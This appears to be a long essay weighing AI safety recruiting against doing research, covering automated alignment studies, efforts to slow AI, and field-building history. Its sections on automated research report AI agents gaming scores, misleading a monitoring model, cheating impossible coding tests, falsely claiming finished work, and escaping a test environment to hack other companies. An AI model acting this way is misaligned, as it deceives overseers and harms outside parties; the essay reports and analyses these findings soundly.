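A recruiter who brings in one person a year, and whose papers would have brought in half a person, therefore has to meet twice the usual threshold. For most researchers j is probably close to zero, because most papers attract nobody to the field. A few papers attract many people, and researchers who write those should keep writing them. But interested readers also need a team or research programme to join, which the Singularity Institute could hardly offer in 2011.

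The formula already accounts for personal fit, because quality is measured relative to the recruiter. A weak researcher who attracts a strong one therefore has a q above 1. Someone whose research is twice as good as the average recruit's, and who brings in half a person a year, has a kq of 0.25. With two years of training, she should recruit only if more than seven years remain. A colleague half as good as the average recruit, who brings in two people a year, has a kq of 4 and should recruit until just over three years remain. The two can therefore rightly choose differently. The formula is hard to apply because people have to judge their own ability, often before they have tried either job. In 2012, one of Muehlhauser's readers, who was still at school, had already concluded that others would contribute more at the Institute. The reader described their own programming as "abysmal" but expected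 to improve quickly, and somebody suggested a call with 80,000 Hours.

### AI systems that do the research

So far the comparison has assumed that people will do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of one kind of alignment research AI agents can already do. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, one as a fellow. They had to correct ten known failures in small open language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and complying with harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. All ten failures already had public tests, so the agents could measure their own progress.

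For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Wait for a monitoring model to check the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
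5. Send it to a separate program for scoring, and post the result where the others can read it.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not win by doing well on one test and ignoring the rest. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen.

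For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

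Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The people had one attempt each and saw no results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The difference in cost is still striking. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost $128 for 6.4 hours, excluding the graphics chips, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

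In a second experiment, which matters more for recruiting, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The experienced person's choice of direction made no measurable difference, although employers say research taste is what they most want from senior people. However, in these runs the tests showed at once whether an idea had worked, so the agents needed little taste. The agents also relied on what people had already published. In a single comparison, removing the literature survey reduced the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

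The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some tried to mislead the monitoring model about what their training data contained. The study excluded these cases, but catching them required someone to design the monitoring.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects that system to be able to work on safety and alignment too. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation by mid-August 2026. Workdays measure how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. More than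 half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The target still weakens the case for recruiting. If someone spends the year from October 2026 recruiting, and the recruits need two years of training, their first full year of research starts in October 2029, 19 months after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. If the target is met and the system can do what these recruits would have done, q falls towards zero, and no value of k can make recruiting the better choice. Someone who does the research now loses much less, because she produces results before the automated researchers arrive, and they can use those results.

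In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain why people may still be needed for alignment research. They distinguish tasks with clear criteria, such as checking a mathematical proof, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. In others, human judges are systematically wrong, and training an AI to satisfy them teaches it to produce convincing mistakes.

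Alignment has at least two tasks of this harder kind. One is deciding what a test shows. Nobody can safely release a powerful AI to find out whether it does harm, so researchers have to infer this from tests of honesty or from weaker models. The other is combining evidence that shares weaknesses. If five independent tests each miss a dangerous model one time in five, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if they all depend on one assumption that is false one time in ten, they could all fail one time in ten. A thousand experiments by copies of the same AI may share far more assumptions than a thousand experiments by different people.

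Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make such errors too. In science, later experiments usually expose them, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. They also cite errors that are still easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

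Chen and colleagues chose failures with reliable tests partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automation was dangerous without them. Together, the two papers weaken the case for recruiting people who would run well-defined experiments and strengthen the case for recruiting people who can design a test, judge what it shows and direct a large number of agents. People with those skills take longer to train. If the apprenticeship lasts five years, then by the formula recruiting can beat doing the research only when more than six years are available. A recruiter who expects to have less time should look for scientists, auditors or security specialists who already have most of the judgement and need to learn the subject.

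### Slowing AI down instead

Researchers and recruiters both take the time left to solve alignment as given, but others think people should work on extending it. MIRI, which had tried for years to build a research team, came to this view in 2023. It made public communication and policy change its top priority, according to *MIRI's April 2024 newsletter* (2024). Its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

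Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained both changes in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which added to their pessimism. The hope came from the public and policymakers, who took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium was the most read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and senators at a forum Bourgon attended took notes while the participants estimated the chance of catastrophe. He thought the policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

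One member of MIRI added a dissenting footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term and that technical work on safety standards would help regulators more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. A commenter feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and only discourage people from doing technical research. Another welcomed the decision but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do the new job. By the end of 2024, MIRI had a communications team and a technical governance team. It still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", according to one of its staff.

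A rough calculation shows why someone might give up research to campaign for slower AI development. McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, so a one-year delay would give them about 600 more person-years of research. A campaigner who gives up a year of average research therefore breaks even by raising the probability of such a delay by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. At that rate, the 30 people McAleese counted at Pause AI and ControlAI would together have to raise it by five percentage points a year, and nobody can measure whether they do. A campaign can also make a delay less likely, for example by turning one political party against it. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that a larger research field makes each year of delay more valuable.

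Todd thinks a one-year delay would be most valuable when AI systems begin to accelerate their own development. He would rather prepare a slowdown now and start building a coalition for it than depend on an immediate slowdown.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" takes a similar approach. It appeared on 28 July 2026, and by the next day more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on ways, including technology and rules, to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one now. He endorsed the letter and would have gone somewhat further.

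According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories went to a government because no company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Every company might prefer that all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so they all continue. The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

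OpenAI's figures suggest that slowing down is difficult even inside one company. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model, and the following week the computing power its researchers used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. They used more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. The restriction may well have made the work safer, since it applied to the model that worried OpenAI most. But it gained little time, and an agreement that named particular models would probably have the same weakness.

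The 1,200 signatories could sign the letter in a few minutes without giving up their research, but building what they asked for would take years of work. Todd points out that a pause will not be practical unless countries can verify that others are observing it, and he wants chips that an authority could switch off in an emergency. This work needs engineers, diplomats and people who understand both AI and government, whom the field already struggles to recruit. But a delay would help recruiters more than almost anything they could do themselves. If recruits need two years of training and four years remain, one extra year lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/2.

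## Can recruiting people make AI more dangerous?

A recruit who leaves the field adds nothing to alignment research, but others may do damage by making AI more powerful or by making the rest of the field think less clearly. Oliver Habryka had spent almost a decade building things for the AI safety community. In January 2023 he thought such damage likely enough that he and his colleague Ben Pace decided to close one of the community's main offices.

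### The Lightcone offices

Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened offices in Berkeley in August 2021. They were for people working on existential risk and for two overlapping communities many of them came from: the rationalists, who had gathered around Yudkowsky's essays, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices, including guests and partygoers. Three organisations were based there, and MATS fellows worked there during their programme. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

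*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) contains the messages in which Habryka and Pace explained the closure to the people who worked there. Habryka had assumed that the community was roughly on track, so helping it grow would help the world. He had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX increased his doubts. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist, and Habryka thought the fraud was not far out of line with the community's general attitude to honesty. He could no longer justify work that would "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

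Pace shared many of these worries, but some of his reasons were more ordinary. Running two sites took too much time, it is hard to experiment with an office, and few new projects had started there except between past collaborators. He had interviewed the leaders of the three organisations and 13 other people, who told him about benefits he hadn't known of. Habryka suspected that he was partly just unhappy about his community becoming more professional, and was finding clever arguments to justify the feeling.

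The closure therefore shows that two well-informed people took the possibility of harm seriously, but neither had measured it. The closure may also have changed little. One reader understood that the organisations in the building had raised money for a new office from Lightcone's funders within weeks.

Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a much larger campus in Berkeley that mostly hosts conferences and courses. When someone asked in early 2025 why this was any better, the team answered that only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, compared with about 100 who had more or less permanent access to the old offices. Lighthaven also charges for most things, and people who pay have less reason to flatter their host. Lightcone still thinks gathering people in one place is useful, so it seems to have regretted supporting a whole community without choosing among its members.

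### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Habryka's most serious charge was that the community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought he would prefer a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain. He didn't document the community's role, but some of its links to OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to trace. Dario Amodei discussed MIRI's research with Yudkowsky in 2013, later co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then co-founded Anthropic. Christiano, once a research associate of the Singularity Institute, also worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky sat on its board.

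In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. The appeal presents this as a success because it means the site reaches people who make important decisions, but the claim also supports Habryka's charge.

These links don't show how much later the companies would have started without the community. One commenter on the closure guessed that the community had brought AGI forward by about five years. Another, evidently Habryka, thought there was about a 3% chance that it had brought AGI forward by more than a decade. He reasoned that hardware keeps getting cheaper, so within ten years somebody would have tried today's methods anyway.

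The argument resumed when *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) encouraged more people to become field-builders. Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds recruitment and training. A reader replied that such work "has probably been strongly net negative to date" if the founding of the three companies counts as one of its effects. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the community for the companies must also credit it with a long public record of worrying about AI, which many people now draw on when they wonder what to do. Another commenter, apparently Bergal, thought that without the community, AI would have arrived only a little later and the world would have been less prepared for it.

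Most recruits don't found companies. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one respondent worked on capabilities, though MATS later listed three, including two who had answered after it compiled the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator and may not belong on the list. Among alumni with jobs or internships, the survey implied a ratio of 35 in safety to one in capabilities, but somebody from MATS put the ratio for jobs at eight to one in the comments on Bergal's post.

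A rough calculation shows how many capabilities recruits would cancel out one safety recruit. Suppose AI will become dangerous once *N* capabilities researchers have worked for *T* years, and *S* safety researchers are working in the meantime. One more safety researcher adds *T* years of safety research. One more capabilities researcher brings the date forward by about *T/N* years, which costs the safety researchers *S* × *T/N* years of work between them. The two effects are equal when

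capabilities recruits / safety recruits = N/S

Todd counts more than 100,000 people working to speed AI up, and McAleese counted about 600 in technical safety. If ten years are left, one extra capabilities researcher would shorten that time by 53 minutes, and the safety field would lose 0.06 years of research. One extra safety researcher would add ten years of research, so it would take about 167 extra capabilities researchers to cancel that out. The commenter from MATS guessed 100 and thought 10 was not unreasonable. On any of these figures, a programme that sends eight people into safety for each one it sends into capabilities does far more good than harm.

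But the calculation treats all recruits as average. The programme would break even only if its one capabilities recruit did as much as about 1,300 (8 × 167) ordinary researchers. That is very unlikely for a member of a pretraining team but conceivable for the founder of an AI company. Field-builders expect a few exceptional people to produce most of a programme's benefit, and a few could also produce most of its harm.

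The ratio was also much lower when the companies began. If 50 people had been trying to build AGI and another 50 trying to make it safe, one recruit to the first group would have cancelled one recruit to the second. Recruitment may therefore have been harmful in the 2010s but be useful now. People who think that alignment research is hopeless and that only buying time matters will reject this calculation, because they don't count an extra safety researcher as a benefit.

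Researchers can also speed up AI while working on safety. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Habryka guessed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models and so attracted a lot of investment. He also feared that it made badly aligned systems look well behaved.

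The usual reply to blaming the safety community for RLHF is that companies wanted models that do what customers ask and would soon have found a similar method. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* used the same argument to question whether the community deserved credit for interpretability, since companies had their own reasons to study it. The argument has to apply to both, so if companies would have developed them at about the same time anyway, the community deserves little blame for RLHF and little credit for interpretability.

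One of Bergal's readers worried that companies use each improvement in safety to release more powerful systems. If a company always deploys systems 10% more powerful than its methods can control, better methods won't close the gap.

To show that recruits do more harm than good through capabilities research, a critic would need complete career histories for a programme's alumni, including those who ignore surveys, and some measure of how much each contributed. For the founders, the critic would need evidence that nobody else was about to start a similar company, which internal letters and investors' records from the time might provide.

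### Warnings that make AI attractive

People who warn about AI usually claim that it will become extremely powerful and that humans may lose control of it. Someone who believes only the first claim has a reason to build AI, and someone who believes both may decide to build it before a less careful person does.

In October 2022 Habryka thought that speeding up AI development had been one of the main effects of talking about alignment. As far as he could see, people who learned about the risk had generally sped it up instead of hesitating. Those who worried about AGI had also contributed a surprisingly large share of the progress towards it. He admitted that they might be more intelligent or more open to strange ideas, in which case some would have worked on AGI even if nobody had warned them about the risk.

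He saw Anthropic's strategy as an example. In his summary, the company would do a lot of capabilities research, get "a seat at the table" when AI became dangerous, and then behave better than the others. He did not think the plan was bound to fail, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders.

Some readers have acted on the first claim alone. According to Lightcone's appeal, many people got rich by investing based on what they had learned on LessWrong, for instance by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia early. This probably did little to speed up AI, because buying shares from another investor gives Nvidia no money to spend on chips.

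AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, was a larger test when it came out in April 2025. The AI Futures team wrote most of it, and Lightcone built the website. It has had more than nine million views, and Lightcone estimates that articles and videos about it have reached around 100 million people. The US vice-president read it. Habryka guesses that the attention has done good, "but it's certainly not obvious!" The number of views doesn't measure what readers conclude. A politician could conclude from the scenario that governments must slow AI down, or that the United States must develop advanced AI first.

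The best reply is that the safety community no longer needs to spread the first claim, because AI companies already make it and anyone can try their products. A warning today therefore mostly adds the second claim. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* points out that many people are already worried about AI, so recruiters don't have to start from scratch. This makes recruiting less likely to backfire among students and the public. It is less reassuring about governments, which have only recently begun to decide how much money and power to put behind AI.

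Researchers could measure part of the effect by giving some students a warning about AI and others an unrelated talk, asking both groups how powerful and how dangerous they expect AI to be, and checking their jobs a few years later. If the warning led several hundred people into capabilities for each one it led into safety, it would do more harm than good on the figures above. But an experiment of affordable size would almost certainly miss the one listener in many thousands who founds a company. Interviews with existing founders and their early investors would be more useful for studying such cases, especially if interviewers asked what each person would otherwise have done.

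### Growth and standards

According to *Building the field of AI safety*, only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, so most of the field has joined since. Funding for recruitment is still growing. Kairos, which supports student groups, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million. When a field grows quickly, newcomers make up a larger share of it, and they are the least able to tell good work from bad. MATS has acknowledged the danger of bringing in too many people with "naive or overly deferent viewpoints".

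Pace saw several signs of this in the community. Someone who came to the Lightcone offices to work on a project was looking for the next Yudkowsky or Christiano, but knew little about Yudkowsky and was repeating a colleague's phrase. Another person had been in the community for less than a year and had a background in a different field, but listed biological risk as an area of expertise on an Oxford conference profile. One interviewee often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or were trying to work out what the community rewarded, because both groups asked much the same questions. Pace also thought that people were too quick to treat any promising researcher as someone to learn from, when fewer than a dozen had produced really great work.

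Experienced people can become more deferential too. A commenter on the closure felt strong pressure in the Bay Area to hold certain opinions to show "good judgement". The pressure had got worse after FTX failed, because there was less money and more depended on seeming reasonable. Habryka had given in to similar pressure when he kept interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices, which he later called "probably a terrible mistake".

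He also worried that the field was adopting machine learning's priorities. If employers look for papers and engineering skill, newcomers will choose problems that lead to papers. But outside standards also have benefits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field escaped the burdens of academia by working outside universities, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference can catch a badly designed experiment, though they may not ask whether it matters for alignment.

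Habryka believed that a substantial share of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the subject look respectable. One commenter put the share at 10 to 20% of the field. Habryka would have included all of DeepMind's safety work. Rohin Shah, who worked there, agreed that some of it belonged in this category and defended that part as worthwhile, but thought including all of it was "pretty wild". They were partly arguing about different things. Persuading colleagues of a real danger is useful, whereas research that only looks like progress can mislead a company about how safe its systems are. Another reader suspected that the two sides also disagreed about who counted as part of the field.

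More people can produce more good work even if the average gets worse. Suppose a field grows from 100 people, of whom 20 do valuable research, to 1,000, of whom 100 do. The share of good researchers has halved, but there are five times as many of them. The growth would be harmful only if the newcomers distracted the 100 good researchers so much that they lost more than four-fifths of their productivity, or if bad research led someone to release a dangerous system.

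Contact with other researchers also helps beginners. One person who spent a summer at the Lightcone offices during MATS reported learning more than three times as fast as before. MATS teaches its fellows to read widely, form testable hypotheses and examine their assumptions. It gives them a research manager who doesn't evaluate them, so they can admit problems they would hide from their mentor. MATS concedes that slower growth would be wiser if there were plenty of time.

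Experienced reviewers could test whether standards have fallen by rating papers from different years with the names and dates removed. The harm would outweigh the benefit if the number of good papers fell as the field grew, or if companies relied on a growing number of safety results that turned out to be wrong. A lower average rating alone would not show this. To measure deference, a fellowship could ask its fellows about disputed questions at the beginning and the end, and check whether their opinions had moved towards those of their own mentors.

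### One funder and a few employers

Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, student groups and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. A newcomer could go from a student group to a first workplace in the field entirely through organisations the team funds, so any blind spot the team has can affect every stage.

This dependence also affects the evidence. In the team's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation it was funding among the four main influences on their careers. 80,000 Hours, one of the funder's grantees, cites the result to argue that the field would have grown much less without field-building. But the funder chose the respondents, mostly people it thought were doing promising work, and probably didn't invite those who had left the field in disgust. Eli Rose, who works on Bergal's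 team, has acknowledged that the survey is poor at detecting harm because people who take part are likely to have benefited.

Lightcone's finances show how much one donor's decision can matter. Rose had worked on its earlier grants and thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. But Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, withdrew from the broad area Lightcone works in, so Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone. In December 2025 Lightcone warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone has an interest in presenting itself as the victim of politics, but Rose's account confirms that Good Ventures withdrew before its advisers had finished assessing the work.

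Having several funders doesn't guarantee several independent opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, now Lightcone's only large institutional funder, asks a group of recommenders where its money should go. In the past, about half of them have had to abstain from decisions about Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff.

Pressure on what people say is harder to document. Habryka reported in 2022 that several influential people had privately asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors. One subject of the posts was OpenAI's apparent failure to take alignment seriously. None of these people had first replied to the posts with an argument. Habryka thought they were mostly worried about reputation, and didn't mention whether any of them controlled grants.

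Employers can have a similar influence. *Have we already lost* (2026) claims that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Anthropic clearly doesn't employ most of the field by headcount, on either McAleese's or Glass.ai's figures, so the claim depends on a judgement of how good its people are, which outsiders can't check. If the claim is right, a mistake about alignment by Anthropic's leaders could misdirect most of the field's best work.

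People who hope to work at a company may also avoid criticising it. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* accused part of the community of defending AI companies for this reason. They pointed out that effective altruists don't found companies to do dangerous virology more responsibly than their competitors. If employees of AI companies start to give away large sums, the field will depend less on Good Ventures and more on people whose wealth comes from those companies.

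Defenders of relying on one large funder can answer that the realistic alternative was often no funder. A foundation can also pay for research that no company would buy, and Bergal urges applicants to form their own views instead of copying what her team has funded before. These are good reasons to take the money, but people may still avoid subjects the funder dislikes.

Researchers could check whether Good Ventures' funding narrowed the field by comparing what its grantees published before and after its withdrawal with the output of similar organisations that had other funders. The funding would have narrowed the field if the grantees dropped important subjects or stopped criticising particular companies, and nobody else took up the work. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if the lost work was worth more than everything the grants paid for.

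### Safety-minded people inside the companies

Defenders of sending people to AI companies argue that if a safety-minded engineer turns down a job on a pretraining team, the company will hire somebody else, so taking the job changes the speed of AI only by the difference between the two engineers' work. The safety-minded engineer might also notice a danger that the replacement would ignore. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was hard to dismiss as the fears of outsiders because the people who signed it worked at AI companies.

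The same reasoning weakens the case for recruiting people to safety teams, since the company might have filled those posts equally well anyway. Defenders of such recruiting therefore have to argue that concern about AI is rarer than engineering skill. This is plausible because the companies have plenty of skilled applicants.

Defenders also argue that a careful company can improve its competitors by developing safety measures cheap enough for them to copy. If good researchers prefer to work there, rivals also have to become more responsible to keep their staff. The argument depends on where the company's money and staff come from. Suppose each dollar spent at a careful company does three-quarters of the harm of a dollar spent at an ordinary one. If every dollar comes from a competitor, the harm falls by a quarter. If every dollar is new investment, the harm increases. The company breaks even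 when three-quarters of its spending replaces spending elsewhere. Habryka feared that Anthropic was mostly "adding another player to an AI arms race". Safety measures that competitors adopted would lower the break-even threshold and be the best evidence for the defenders' argument.

Bergal accepts that field-building can misrepresent ideas, alienate possible allies and give power to people who then do damage. Her best guess is that the work has still been very positive overall, even allowing for Bankman-Fried, but she doesn't give a calculation. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, told her that efforts to make people think through the implications of powerful AI had "gone quite well historically". He was also glad that much of the research from MATS existed. His view is better evidence than a recruiter's would be, although Bergal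 chose whom to ask.

By 2026 Habryka no longer treated recruitment as simply good or bad, and thought he could predict which kinds would be very good and which very bad. His short test was whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. Bergal likewise thinks people can be sceptical of some field-building and enthusiastic about the rest. MATS is hard to classify by Habryka's test because its alumni have gone both to the UK's AI Security Institute and to pretraining work at Anthropic. Outsiders could apply the test if MATS published how many of its alumni work in each kind of job and what they do there.
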